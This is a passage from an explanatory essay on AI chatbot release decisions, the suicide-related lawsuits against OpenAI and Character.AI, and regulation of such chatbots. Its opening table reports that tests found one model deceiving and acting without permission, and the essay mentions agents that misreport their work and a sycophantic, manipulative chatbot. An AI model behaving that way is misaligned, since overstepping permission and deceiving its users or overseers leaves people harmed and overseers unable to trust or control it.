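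| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Tests found replies that acknowledged self-harm as a source of relief | Added instructions that partly corrected the fault, then launched |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests showed more deception and more action without permission than in the previous model | Cancelled |

In both cases where OpenAI held back a release, someone had measured a fault. In April 2025, testers had only an impression of a fault, while the figures showed that users liked the model. An organisation that trusts numbers more than judgement will tend to release products with faults it has not learned to measure.

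But measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic had found the fault in Fable 5.1 in tests before launch. Anthropic could quickly fix part of the problem through the system prompt, while OpenAI may have had no such fix for GPT-6.1 Astra. Business customers also have reason to avoid an agent that misreports its work, whereas a lonely user may enjoy a chatbot that flatters them. OpenAI may also have become more careful after 2025. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

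These five cases are also unrepresentative. If a company finds that an update responds badly to suicidal users, it can quietly keep the old version and release a better update a month later, and outsiders would probably never hear about it. They heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because Jain gave an interview, and about the doubts over HH because the launch failed in public. We therefore don't know how many launches, if any, companies have stopped to protect vulnerable users. Outsiders also know much less about such decisions at Google, Meta and the makers of companion apps.

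Small companies may find it easier to stop. The founders of Yara AI closed their therapy app over safety fears, a step OpenAI has never taken with ChatGPT, but they had few users and had already run out of money. Their decision shows that developers can act on their own judgement without waiting for an injury, but it doesn't show that they would close a very profitable app.

### What return visits measure

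In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT, and some employees wondered why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for judging an update. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the measure to the New York Times, saying that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful.

Many people return to a chatbot because it helps them, but someone who is dependent on it also comes back every day. A rise in return visits therefore cannot show whether an update is good for people, and it is least informative when staff already suspect that the model is too prone to prolonging conversations. OpenAI could learn more by checking who was returning. If most of the increase came from people who already spent hours a day on ChatGPT, or from conversations that its classifiers had flagged for distress, that would be a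 reason to delay the release. If it came from people who asked about a recipe one day and returned the next day to ask about another, there would be less reason for concern.

### How quickly a company can undo a release

OpenAI could undo HH within days because the fault was so blatant that users were joking about it, but subtler faults lasted longer. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigators were then searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Raines' lawyers allege that software was already flagging their son's messages, which would mean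 that the company had warnings its investigators were not looking for.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises while talking with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters could not show that the chatbot caused these crises, and most of the cases did not involve HH, which was available for less than a week. Even a company that can reverse an update in a day must first notice that something is wrong.

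Users may also come to depend on a model before the company acts on a subtler fault in it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 21 months when OpenAI retired it. The company had to choose between keeping a model that outside experts considered less safe and taking it away from the users most attached to it.

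## What courts and legislators require before and after release

OpenAI decided for itself when to launch, roll back and retire GPT-4o. A government can give outsiders a say in such decisions in two ways. It can require approval before sale, so that a company may not offer a product until a public body accepts the evidence that it is safe enough. Or it can rely on liability after harm, so that a company may release what it likes but must compensate the people it wrongfully injures. The US requires approval for new medicines, but relies mostly on liability for ladders and, so far, for chatbots.

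People can't decide which system to prefer just from their view on delay. Someone who wants early release may still think a company should pay heavily for its mistakes, and someone who wants delay may doubt that a regulator could keep up with the products.

### How product liability applies to a chatbot

Under strict liability, a company must compensate people injured by a defective product even if it made the product carefully. The rule covers products but not services, and OpenAI's court filings call ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Judges have disagreed about how to classify social media. In 2023 a California judge dismissed a claim against Facebook because it was more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state asked whether each disputed feature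 was a product. If ChatGPT is a service, families can still argue that OpenAI ran it carelessly, but they can't use strict liability, which is easier to prove.

In California, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. In weighing risks against benefits, jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, and whether that design would have been more expensive or less useful. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the state's supreme court held that once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. A company sued over a death may therefore have to produce much of the evidence that a regulator would have demanded before sale.

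The jury weighs the disputed design, not the whole product. OpenAI could not cite ChatGPT's usefulness for homework to defend a design that lets the chatbot continue a conversation after its software has flagged a crisis, because a safer version would help with homework too.

The Raines' original complaint describes such a version. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, it argues that OpenAI could have stopped dangerous conversations and already used the technology to block requests for copyrighted material. Those blocks show that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but not that interrupting would have been safer, because a suicidal teenager whose chatbot stops replying may have nobody else to talk to. A design that kept the conversation going but insisted that the user seek outside help would be easier to defend.

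National Law Review raises the more basic difficulty of identifying which part of a chatbot's design was defective, since nobody programs its individual replies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that developers do not know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. But a family does not have to explain the model's inner workings if it can point to a safeguard that would have changed the result. For example, Anthropic's instructions on claude.ai made Opus 5 noticeably safer in long conversations about suicide.

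Many courts do not let jurors treat a later repair as proof that the original design was defective, for fear of discouraging repairs, but California allows it in strict-liability cases. Its supreme court reasoned in 1974 that a mass manufacturer would improve its product anyway to avoid further lawsuits. OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT in October 2025 could therefore help people harmed earlier that year argue that a safer chatbot was possible, though they would have to show that it was possible at the time.

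A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a danger it knew about or should have discovered. A family that sues has to show that a proper warning would probably have made a difference. A warning would do little for someone who already believes the chatbot is conscious, but it might lead a parent to look at a child's conversations.

### Negligence and the cost of waiting

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. Skipping a precaution is careless if:

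*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of that harm. Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $20 million and cut the chance of releasing a fault that kills 20 people from 30% to 10%. The extra testing would prevent four deaths on average. If a court valued each death at $10 million, the expected benefit would be $40 million, and skipping the extra testing would be careless.

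These numbers are invented, and juries rarely calculate like this, but the formula shows where the argument about substitutes enters a negligence case. If the chatbot would have prevented three deaths during that month, the burden of waiting rises to $50 million and release becomes reasonable. A company that relies on this defence needs evidence that the chatbot would have prevented those deaths.

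Some plaintiffs claim negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law counts as carelessness. Four of the eight cases that lawyers first asked the California court to group include such claims, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers' memorandum cites the state's laws on involuntary manslaughter and assisting suicide. The law on assisting suicide covers anyone who "deliberately" aids or encourages it, so it is hard to apply to a company that never saw the reply its software generated.

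Whichever claim they use, families must show that a fault in the chatbot was more likely than not a substantial factor in the death. It need not have been the only cause, so a history of suicidal thoughts does not automatically defeat the claim. But courts have often treated suicide as the person's own independent act, which can mean that others who contributed to it are not liable. Families will have to persuade a court that the death was a foreseeable result of the chatbot's design.

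In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make when someone has told the chatbot about the danger, as when a user writes to ChatGPT for months about wanting to die.

### How a rushed release counts as evidence

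According to Fortune (2025), the seven lawsuits of November 2025 allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o prematurely despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative. Arshad (2025) reports in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that the Raines' lawyers also said they would prove OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market for money.

Rushing a release is not a separate legal wrong. It hardly matters in a strict-liability claim, which depends on whether the design was defective. It matters more in a negligence claim, because a reasonable company tests for dangers it can foresee. It could also increase the damages. California allows punitive damages on top of compensation if there is clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously disregarded people's safety. An email overruling a safety team could be such evidence.

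The family still has to link the haste to the fault. The hurried tests of GPT-4o in May 2024 would be weak evidence, because they covered catastrophic risks, not conversations with people in distress. The family would have a stronger case if it showed that OpenAI had reason to test long conversations about suicide but did not, or that OpenAI saw bad results and launched anyway.

Lawsuits can reveal such evidence because each side can demand the other's internal documents. National Law Review expects this process, along with expert testimony, to show which extra safeguards are feasible. Regulators and researchers could then use whatever becomes public.

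### The free-speech defence and the Character.AI ruling

In the suit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly because the First Amendment, which protects free speech, gives users a right to receive what its chatbot writes. Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case in May 2025. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", she wrote, as Futurism reports. (An LLM is a large language model.)

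Conway also held that the app counted as a product in claims about its design features. She dismissed the claim that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let Garcia proceed against Google for its role in developing Character.AI, according to ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*.

The ruling decided only that the case could continue. Conway did not find that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death, and she did not permanently reject the speech defence. She later refused to let the company appeal early. Peart and colleagues note that Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle the suits several families had brought over teenagers' suicides, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

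Supporters of the speech defence, including one in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, fear that juries will punish creators for the reactions of a tiny fraction of their audience. In the same article, the law professor Mary Anne Franks replies that output can count as speech and still lack protection, and that some states make it a crime to tell someone to kill themselves. Her reply is strongest where a chatbot encouraged suicide directly, but much of the harm in the lawsuits came from flattery or sympathy, which the law has less reason to forbid.

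Whether chatbots' replies are protected speech matters even more for approval before release than for liability. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require official permission before someone may speak. If they treated the replies as protected speech, a government might still be able to make companies pay for certain injuries but find it very hard to license the chatbots. It would have a better chance of defending rules about design, such as how a company checks ages or sends alerts.

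Companies may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims over content that other people post. The defence fits chatbots poorly because the company's own model writes the reply. Peart and colleagues report that no court had decided by October 2025 whether Section 230 covers chatbot replies. Even social media companies, whose users do write the posts, have struggled with this defence when plaintiffs challenge the design of the service. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge rejected it again in November 2025 and sent three cases to trial.

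### The California proceeding against OpenAI

The largest group of cases is in San Francisco Superior Court, where Judge Stephen Murphy approved coordination on 3 February 2026 as proceeding number 5431 (*Order Re*, 2026). Coordination lets the two sides argue common questions and exchange documents only once.

OpenAI supported the grouping. Matthew Raine and the bank representing Suzanne Adams's estate opposed it. Murphy's order paused all 12 cases, including Raine's, which was already five months old, until a new judge took over. Grouping saves work and avoids contradictory rulings, but a family with an early case may have to wait for the others.

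By July 2026 the proceeding involved about two dozen suits against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member committee to run the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Tech Justice Law expects the suits it filed in October, including the Habib family's, to join the proceeding.

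Reports up to early December mention no trial date and no ruling on whether the complaints are legally sound. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* said the families were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Swift reported that the litigation could last years.

A federal court may reach some of these questions sooner. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that Judge Seeborg refused in April 2026 to pause a suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate until the state cases ended. The federal suit is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Soelberg's suicide, while the state case concerns his killing of his mother.

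Courts can act much faster when the threat is specific. A woman who feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her asked a San Francisco judge to keep his account blocked. The judge agreed within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But OpenAI had already suspended the account, and blocking one man's access is a much smaller step than withdrawing a product that a billion people use.

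### State suits over claims of safety

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI and Altman broke the state's law against deceptive and unfair business practices by marketing ChatGPT as safe, trustworthy and reliable. It cites posts that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and others that encouraged people to use ChatGPT to manage their health care. It says the advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT could be wrong.

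Florida also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, a legal term for something that unreasonably harms the public, and wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI tried to keep the case away from a state jury. In September, a federal judge returned the case to state court, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026).

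On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are not eight independent investigations. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. They accuse it of rushing from one model to the next without enough testing, and say ChatGPT's 12+ and 13+ age ratings helped make it look safe. A secondary charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

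This approach avoids some of the families' difficulties. A state generally does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, only that the company's claims were likely to mislead people. OpenAI's free-speech defence is also weaker, because the First Amendment does not protect false advertising. OpenAI could still argue that a word like "trustworthy" is too vague to be false, but a promise that parents will receive an alert is much easier to check.

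The weakness of a false advertising charge is that OpenAI could answer it by changing the advertisements. If it told parents plainly that ChatGPT often misses signs of distress, it might be free to keep selling the same product. That disclosure would help families choose, and few companies would want to make it, so the threat of a charge may still encourage repairs.

In response to the October suits, OpenAI defended its protections for different age groups and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide rules. Common Sense Media's tests, published a week earlier, are evidence that some of those protections did not work as advertised. No court has ruled on the states' allegations.

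### Rules already in force

New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both bar companies from operating a companion chatbot without a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including crisis referrals. California lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation, while New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

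These laws can delay a launch, since companies are not allowed to operate without a procedure. But no official tests the chatbot first, so the delay need only last as long as it takes to write the procedure. Peart and colleagues point out that both laws cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The laws don't cover distress that emerges gradually through everyday remarks, which most of the models in the Peart study missed.

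Illinois went further in August 2025, when it barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Licensed therapists may use AI for paperwork but may not let it make treatment decisions or talk to clients as a therapist. The law can keep a therapy app off the market however well it performs in tests. But it may not cover a general-purpose chatbot whose maker does not present it as therapy, so the state could end up removing apps built for mental health while people still use general-purpose chatbots for therapy.

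In California, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it planned how their daughter would stop taking her epilepsy drug, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If a court agreed, OpenAI's description of ChatGPT would matter less than what the chatbot did.

The federal rules on medical devices still depend on that description, so a chatbot's maker can avoid the approval system by promising less, without making the chatbot any safer.

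The United Kingdom has a similar gap. Peart and colleagues report that it regulates some mental-health software as medical devices and that its Online Safety Act covers some generative AI services, but that general-purpose assistants have so far fallen outside the act's definitions. If Parliament closed the gap, companies would have to reduce content that promotes suicide or encourages serious self-harm.

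### Proposals to bar minors and federal resistance

In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that came close to making safety a condition of sale. It would have banned offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, saying it might unintentionally ban minors from using such tools altogether. His concern was reasonable because no developer could meet that condition, though one could meet a limit on how often a chatbot fails.

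The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the same month, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. Another Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their makers in federal court. That would settle the argument over whether AI systems are products or services, but companies would still decide whether to release them, whereas the GUARD Act could keep a product from a whole group of users.

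In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. By May 2026 the department and Elon Musk's company xAI were fighting Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). Trump's order also called for a national law that would override state AI rules, except those protecting children. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but if Congress or the courts followed its approach, states might be able to protect only minors from chatbots.

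| Rule | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|
| US medical-device law | Yes, if the maker intends the chatbot for diagnosis or treatment |
| Illinois's therapy law | Yes, and it can keep AI therapy off the market indefinitely |
| California's and New York's companion laws | Only until the company has a crisis procedure |
| Suits by families | Not directly, though the threat of damages may persuade a company to wait |
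| State suits over marketing | Not before launch, but a court could later order changes |

### Whether liability deters a bad release

Lawsuits can lead companies to change a product long before a verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls within weeks of the Raines' suit, and Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors while Garcia's case was pending. Legislators and reporters were also pressing both companies, so the suits may not have been decisive.

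Lawsuits are a weak deterrent if most injured people never sue. Suppose that releasing a chatbot early would cause 100 deaths, that a court would value each at $10 million, and that waiting would cost the company $200 million. The harm would total $1 billion, so the company ought to wait. But if one family in ten sues and half of those win, the company expects to pay only $50 million, and early release is more profitable. Damages in each successful case would have to be 20 times as high for the company to pay for all the harm.

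A small company may also be unable to pay damages. Yara AI had run out of money before it closed, so an injured user would have had little to gain by suing it. Compulsory insurance would help, and an insurer would have its own reasons to ask for test results before a launch.

Liability can also make a company too cautious. The company pays damages to people its chatbot harms but receives nothing extra for those it saves, so it might withhold a chatbot that does more good than harm. California's risk-benefit test would reduce this danger if companies could prove the benefits, but currently none can.

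The hardest problem to solve is that a verdict can come after the company has retired the model. A verdict may compensate Adam Raine's parents and warn other companies, but it will concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT before any jury had considered it.

### Whether approval can keep up

Requiring approval before release can protect even the first users, and it does not depend on a grieving family finding the evidence. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the data and the money for tests.

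Its main weakness is that it is slow, while a company may change its chatbot every few weeks. The FDA partly addresses this problem for medical software that uses AI by letting a company submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the agency accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. A regulator could similarly let a chatbot company update its product as long as each version passed agreed tests, and require a new application for something like a memory feature or a romantic persona. This would work only if the tests covered the right faults, and OpenAI's own tests failed to do so in April 2025.

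Approval also favours large firms, because it costs the same however few users a product has. If an application cost $5 million, that would be half a cent for each of ChatGPT's billion users but $1,000 each for an app with 5,000. Small developers would sell their businesses or give up, leaving the survivors with fewer rivals to push them to improve. But a regulator doesn't have to require a clinical trial from everyone. Even a very small company could afford to run VERA-MH, the test for suicide risk. Having outsiders check the results and the finished product would be the expensive part.

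Legislators would also have to decide whether approval protects a company from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that FDA approval of the riskiest medical devices blocks many claims under state law. A similar rule for chatbots would give companies a strong reason to seek approval, but it could leave people injured by a fault the tests had missed with no one to sue.
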